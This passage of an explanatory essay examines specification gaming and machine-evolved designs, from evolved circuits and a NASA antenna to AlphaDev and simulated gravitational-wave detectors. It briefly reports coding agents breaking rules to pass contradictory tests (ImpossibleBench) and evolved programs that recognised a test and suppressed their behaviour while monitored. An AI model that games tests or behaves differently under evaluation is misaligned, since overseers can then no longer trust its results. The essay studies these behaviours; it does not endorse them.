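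But these designs were useless to the people who had asked for them. Nobody could build the lens system, and the physicists were irritated. Thompson, by contrast, measured the temperatures at which his circuit went wrong and still considered it a success for his purpose. He had no customer who needed it to work in a cold room. When he later wanted circuits that tolerated different chips and temperatures, he included those conditions in the tests.

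The objection also makes the term very broad. Every design fails somewhere outside the conditions its makers tested. If all such failures were specification gaming, the term would cover a bridge that collapses in an unprecedented flood. It would no longer distinguish a search that solved the wrong problem from one that solved the right problem within certain limits.

The objection is stronger when a design passes to someone else. If a manufacturer had used Thompson's score as the specification for a commercial tone detector, the same circuit would have been a good example of specification gaming, because the manufacturer would have wanted something the score didn't measure. So the label depends on whose purpose the design is meant to serve. Layzell wanted an oscillator, so the radio was a failure for that purpose, though it was a welcome result in research on how new senses evolve. An engineer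 who wants to install either circuit needs to know where it stops working, whether or not the failure counts as specification gaming.

### Measuring cheating in language models

AI researchers now try to measure how often language models game specifications. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and others that gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule, so the pass rate measures cheating directly.

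The old anecdotes can't show how often specification gaming happens. Bird and Layzell report only that "some" circuits amplified radio signals. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Such stories show that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system, but they leave out the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

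But a single case can show in detail how a score misleads, especially in a system as small as Layzell's. The radios had good fitness scores but failed his standard for success, which was a frequency within 1% of the target and an output of at least 100 millivolts. He and Bird found out why by looking at the signals on an oscilloscope.

The anecdotes also show that behaviour can look deceptive without any intention to deceive. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he tested it in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves in response. Programs that did this survived the test and could then copy themselves quickly in the main environment.

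Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, but this only partly solved the problem. Some programs only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so they could look slow during the test. He finally solved it by monitoring how fast the programs copied themselves in the main environment and removing any that were faster than their ancestors.

These programs had no concept of being tested, and Layzell's circuits had no information about what he wanted. Selection acted only on the results. A coding agent on ImpossibleBench has the written specification as well as the tests, so when it breaks a rule to pass, its designers can't blame the failure entirely on a requirement they forgot to state. The anecdotes therefore can't explain why a language model cheats when its instructions are clear. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* argues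 that researchers still lack a theory of when and why reward hacking happens, and looks to criminology for one, without claiming that machines are offenders.

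## Later machine-made designs reported in the same way, 2006 to 2026

Reports of later machine-made designs often sound like the stories about Hillis's networks and Thompson's circuit. But people understand some of the newer designs far better than others, and some exist only in simulation.

### An antenna that went into space

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched three Space Technology 5 satellites carrying antennas whose design a computer had evolved. The antennas look like bent paperclips. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) describe the design in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. They used two evolutionary algorithms, one that represented each candidate as a tree of instructions for constructing an antenna and one that represented it as a list of numbers. They built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the one that the mission's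 contractor had designed by hand.

Then the planned orbit changed, which changed the requirements for the antenna. The team altered little except the fitness functions and ran the algorithms again. According to Tech Briefs, they had designed, built and tested two new prototypes within a month, and one of those designs flew. Pierre Marchal had proposed much the same repair for faulty evolved circuits. It worked here partly because engineers can specify what an antenna must do and measure how a finished one radiates in every direction, so they could trust the antenna without being able to explain each bend in the wire.

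Hornby, Globus and colleagues claimed that evolution could find antennas "more effective than would otherwise be developed". One contractor's antenna is weak evidence for that, since another engineer might have designed a better one. But the contractor's antenna was a real design for the same mission, which makes it a better comparison than Thompson had. Lohn, Hornby and Linden, who entered the evolved antenna in a competition for results that rival human work, mostly stressed the time and expertise that hand design takes. Tech Briefs highlighted a claim that anyone can check, that the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

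### The instruction that AlphaDev saved

Researchers at Google DeepMind took up Hillis's subject, sorting, in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes AlphaDev, a system that writes short sorting programs in a processor's own instructions. The researchers set up the task as a game in which each move adds one instruction. After each move, the computer runs the unfinished program on test sequences and gives a reward based on how many outputs are correct and how fast the program is. A neural network trained on earlier games guides the search towards promising instructions.

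For lists of a fixed length, the human benchmarks were sorting networks translated into instructions.

| Values to sort | Comparators in the smallest network | Instructions in the human benchmark | Instructions in AlphaDev's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

The instruction counts for the human-written programs fit a formula of two instructions to load and store each value, plus four for each comparator. The networks already had the fewest comparators possible, so AlphaDev saved instructions inside the comparators rather than by using fewer of them.

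Mankowitz and colleagues explain one saving, which they call the swap move, with the last two comparators of a three-value network. These take inputs A, B and C, and the first output must be the smallest of the three. An earlier comparator has already put B and C in order, so C can't be smaller than B. The program only needs the smaller of A and B, which takes one fewer instruction. A second saving, the copy move, also removes a comparison whose result is already known, in a network for eight values.

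So the researchers could say which instruction was unnecessary and why, which Hillis had been unable to do for his sorters. The explanation was probably much easier to find because their programs are much shorter than a 61-comparator network, and because the researchers compared them with human-written programs that did the same job in nearly the same way.

The programs are also easy to verify. If a program only compares and moves values, its behavior depends only on their order. Counting ties, three values have 13 possible orders and five have 541, so every case can be tested. The fixed-length routines are now part of LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people use.

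Programs for lists of varying length contain branches, so a shorter one isn't always faster. Rewarding shorter programs produced one for up to five values with 63 instructions instead of 115. Because the team wanted speed, they also ran the search with measured running time as the reward. The resulting programs were about 4% to 6% faster than the human-written ones.

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev had surpassed algorithms "honed by scientists and engineers over decades", and mentioned search results as one thing that depends on sorting. The claim to have surpassed them is fair for lists of three and five values, but AlphaDev only tied on lists of four. Large sorts call these small routines repeatedly, although cutting a few percent from one routine's time cuts a smaller percentage from the whole sort.

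### Chips that "humans cannot understand"

The coverage of the wireless chips comes closest to the 1990s stories. The chips come from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, working with researchers in India. Karahan, Liu and colleagues published the method on 30 December 2024 in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*.

High-frequency chips contain patterns of metal that filter, split or combine signals. Engineers normally start from a template of familiar parts and adjust it, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the group. The new method starts from the required behaviour. A neural network predicts how any pattern will respond, much faster than a full electromagnetic simulation can. An evolutionary algorithm uses those predictions to search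 for a pattern that behaves as required. The winning patterns can look random because nothing in the search favours familiar parts. The team had a handful of them made, and they worked.

Wireless Design Online (2025) carried the university's announcement, in which Sengupta calls the designs unintuitive and unlikely to come from a human mind. He also said that people can't really understand them, though they can work better. So, as with Thompson, the most quotable line came from the researcher. MathWorks, a software company, described the chips on its blog as next to impossible for humans to understand, and Hackster's headline was *Does This Count as Alien Technology?*

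Engineers know the physics of these patterns and can calculate the response of any one of them. Sengupta's remark supports only the claim that they lack a short explanation of why a particular arrangement of metal gives the response it does. Hillis lacked the same kind of explanation for his sorters.

This matters less for a metal pattern than it would for an aircraft controller, because engineers can verify the pattern almost as thoroughly as a small sorting network. Its output is proportional to its input, so they can measure its response to single signals and predict its response to any mixture of signals in the range tested. For a pattern with four ports, they send a signal into each port in turn and measure its strength and delay at all four, which makes sixteen measurements at each frequency. An amplifier built around such a pattern needs more tests, because a transistor's output isn't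 always proportional to its input.

The announcement's clearest comparison with human designers is that the system does in hours what takes them weeks of skilled work. Sengupta cautions in the MathWorks article that there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct", and according to the article, the system can produce arrangements that don't work at all. A neural network's predictions can be wrong for some patterns, and a search for high scores may well find those patterns.

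### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by splitting a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts of lasers and mirrors. A journal published the work in April 2025.

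The search begins with a grid of cells, each containing a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror almost fully transparent has nearly the same effect as removing it, so the program, called Urania, can change the layout by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers. Urania keeps a pool of thousands of designs and improves about a thousand at a time, choosing the better ones more often. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it calculates which small changes will raise the score. It also removes parts that make no difference.

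Krenn and colleagues were unusually careful about the human design they used as a baseline. They took LIGO Voyager, a design for a future upgrade, and first tuned more than 50 of its settings for each kind of signal. For low-frequency signals, their best design improved sensitivity by up to 9.5 times over the original Voyager but only 2.2 times over the tuned one, so the gain over the original came mostly from tuning rather than from the new layout.

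They report 50 designs that beat this baseline, although the groups they list add up to 59. All the results come from a simulator, and nobody has built any of the detectors.

The simulation also produced a case of specification gaming. Urania scored each design at 100 frequencies, because with fewer it found what Krenn and colleagues call "pathological solutions", which were extremely sensitive at the frequencies tested and presumably poor in between. This fault is easy to check for, since a computer can recalculate a finished design's sensitivity at many more frequencies.

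Physical effects missing from the score are harder to notice. The simplified designs turned out to have unacceptable thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. Krenn and colleagues had to optimise them again with mirrors at least 5 metres apart instead of 10 centimetres, and one design still needs better coatings to give its full benefit. *Generative Optical Design*, a project page from Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, lists other effects the simulations leave out, such as noise from keeping the mirrors aligned, and warns that including them may change which layouts are best.

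A real detector would also need some precise parts. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing one mirror setting can alter the sensitivity by orders of magnitude. Krenn and colleagues shifted settings by 1% and 0.1% and could usually recover the lost sensitivity by retuning the lasers, but some parts had to be made very accurately.

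Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues made the search much faster by replacing most of the simulation with a neural network. For their largest grid, the search reached a target sensitivity in under three and a half hours instead of 32. They then checked the proposed designs in the original simulator and retrained the network on the results, including those for designs whose performance it had predicted wrongly. These checks can catch the network's mistakes, but not errors caused by effects the simulator omits.

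### What the physicists managed to explain

Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the designs by hand and worked out the physics. All three light LIGO's L-shaped arms in an unusual way. In the all-purpose design, two laser beams enter from the far ends of the arms and meet at a beamsplitter in the corner. Because the beams are exactly out of step, their ordinary light cancels at the output while the two arms' signals add together. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar arrangement decades earlier.

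The supernova design adds two mirrors weighing 10 grams each. Light pushes on them, and their movement alters the light, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a new version of a known effect called an optical spring. So the explanation gave them an idea that other designers could use, even if nobody builds that detector.

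However, making a design readable could reduce its performance. The third design, for signals from neutron stars just after they merge, lost half its sensitivity when the researchers simplified it. The volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so the readable version would cover about an eighth as much. The tidier networks that Clune and colleagues evolved had not performed worse.

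Kuthunur (2025), in *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, reported on Space.com that the designs could expand the observable volume of the universe by a factor of 50. The researchers had made the same claim, but with the words "up to", in a workshop abstract also called *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. The factor of 50 fits only the designs for observing neutron stars after a merger. For these, the 2023 paper gives an average sensitivity gain of 4.1 times and a possible 69-fold increase in detections, leaving out thermal noise. If the simplified version has half that sensitivity, its gain in volume is closer to nine times. The best design for supernovae might detect about four times as many.

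### Bizarre experiments, and one that somebody built

In July 2025, Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reported that Adhikari at first found Urania's early designs "really not comprehensible by people" and said they looked like "alien things". The team then cleaned them up and spent months working out what one of them did. That design had a three-kilometre ring between the main detector and the output, which the physicists came to think reduced quantum noise in a way Russian theorists had described decades before.

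Quanta's article includes all of this, but a reader who stops at "alien things" would miss it. Adhikari also told the magazine that LIGO could have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if they had had these ideas when building it. Cubing that to get the gain in volume gives an increase of between a third and a half, much smaller than the fiftyfold figure suggests.

"But they work" is true of a different experiment in the article. Krenn's group had used other software, PyTheus, to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. Entangled particles share a single quantum state. The physicist Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed a method for entangling such particles in the early 1990s. PyTheus started from a general network of possible experiments and adjusted it until the calculated output matched the desired state. The result was simpler than Zeilinger's method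 and so unfamiliar that Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong". His team found that it used an idea from another branch of optics and confirmed mathematically that it should work. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building it successfully.

Most of the detectors have not yet received that kind of attention. A press release, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, describes many of the tricks in the designs as "still completely alien" to the researchers. Hanks, the editor of The Debrief, called them "a bit baffling, for now". Both descriptions are reasonable, since the 2023 paper explains three of at least 50 designs. But Krenn says in the release that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done", which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Kelly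 drew in the 1990s.

Krenn has a practical reason for wanting to understand these designs. Scientific American reports that when his group finally understood a solution from an earlier program, MELVIN, they could generalise it immediately. Understanding MELVIN's output could take days or weeks, so they developed a successor, THESEUS, whose output they could usually follow almost at once.

Krenn's group has since tried to get the general rule directly. The AlphaGalileo press release *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a system that writes computer code that researchers can read, covering a whole family of experiments. It may be hard to see why a design for four particles works, but code that also has to work for six or eight must capture some of what those designs have in common. People can then read the rule in the code and test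 it on a larger case.
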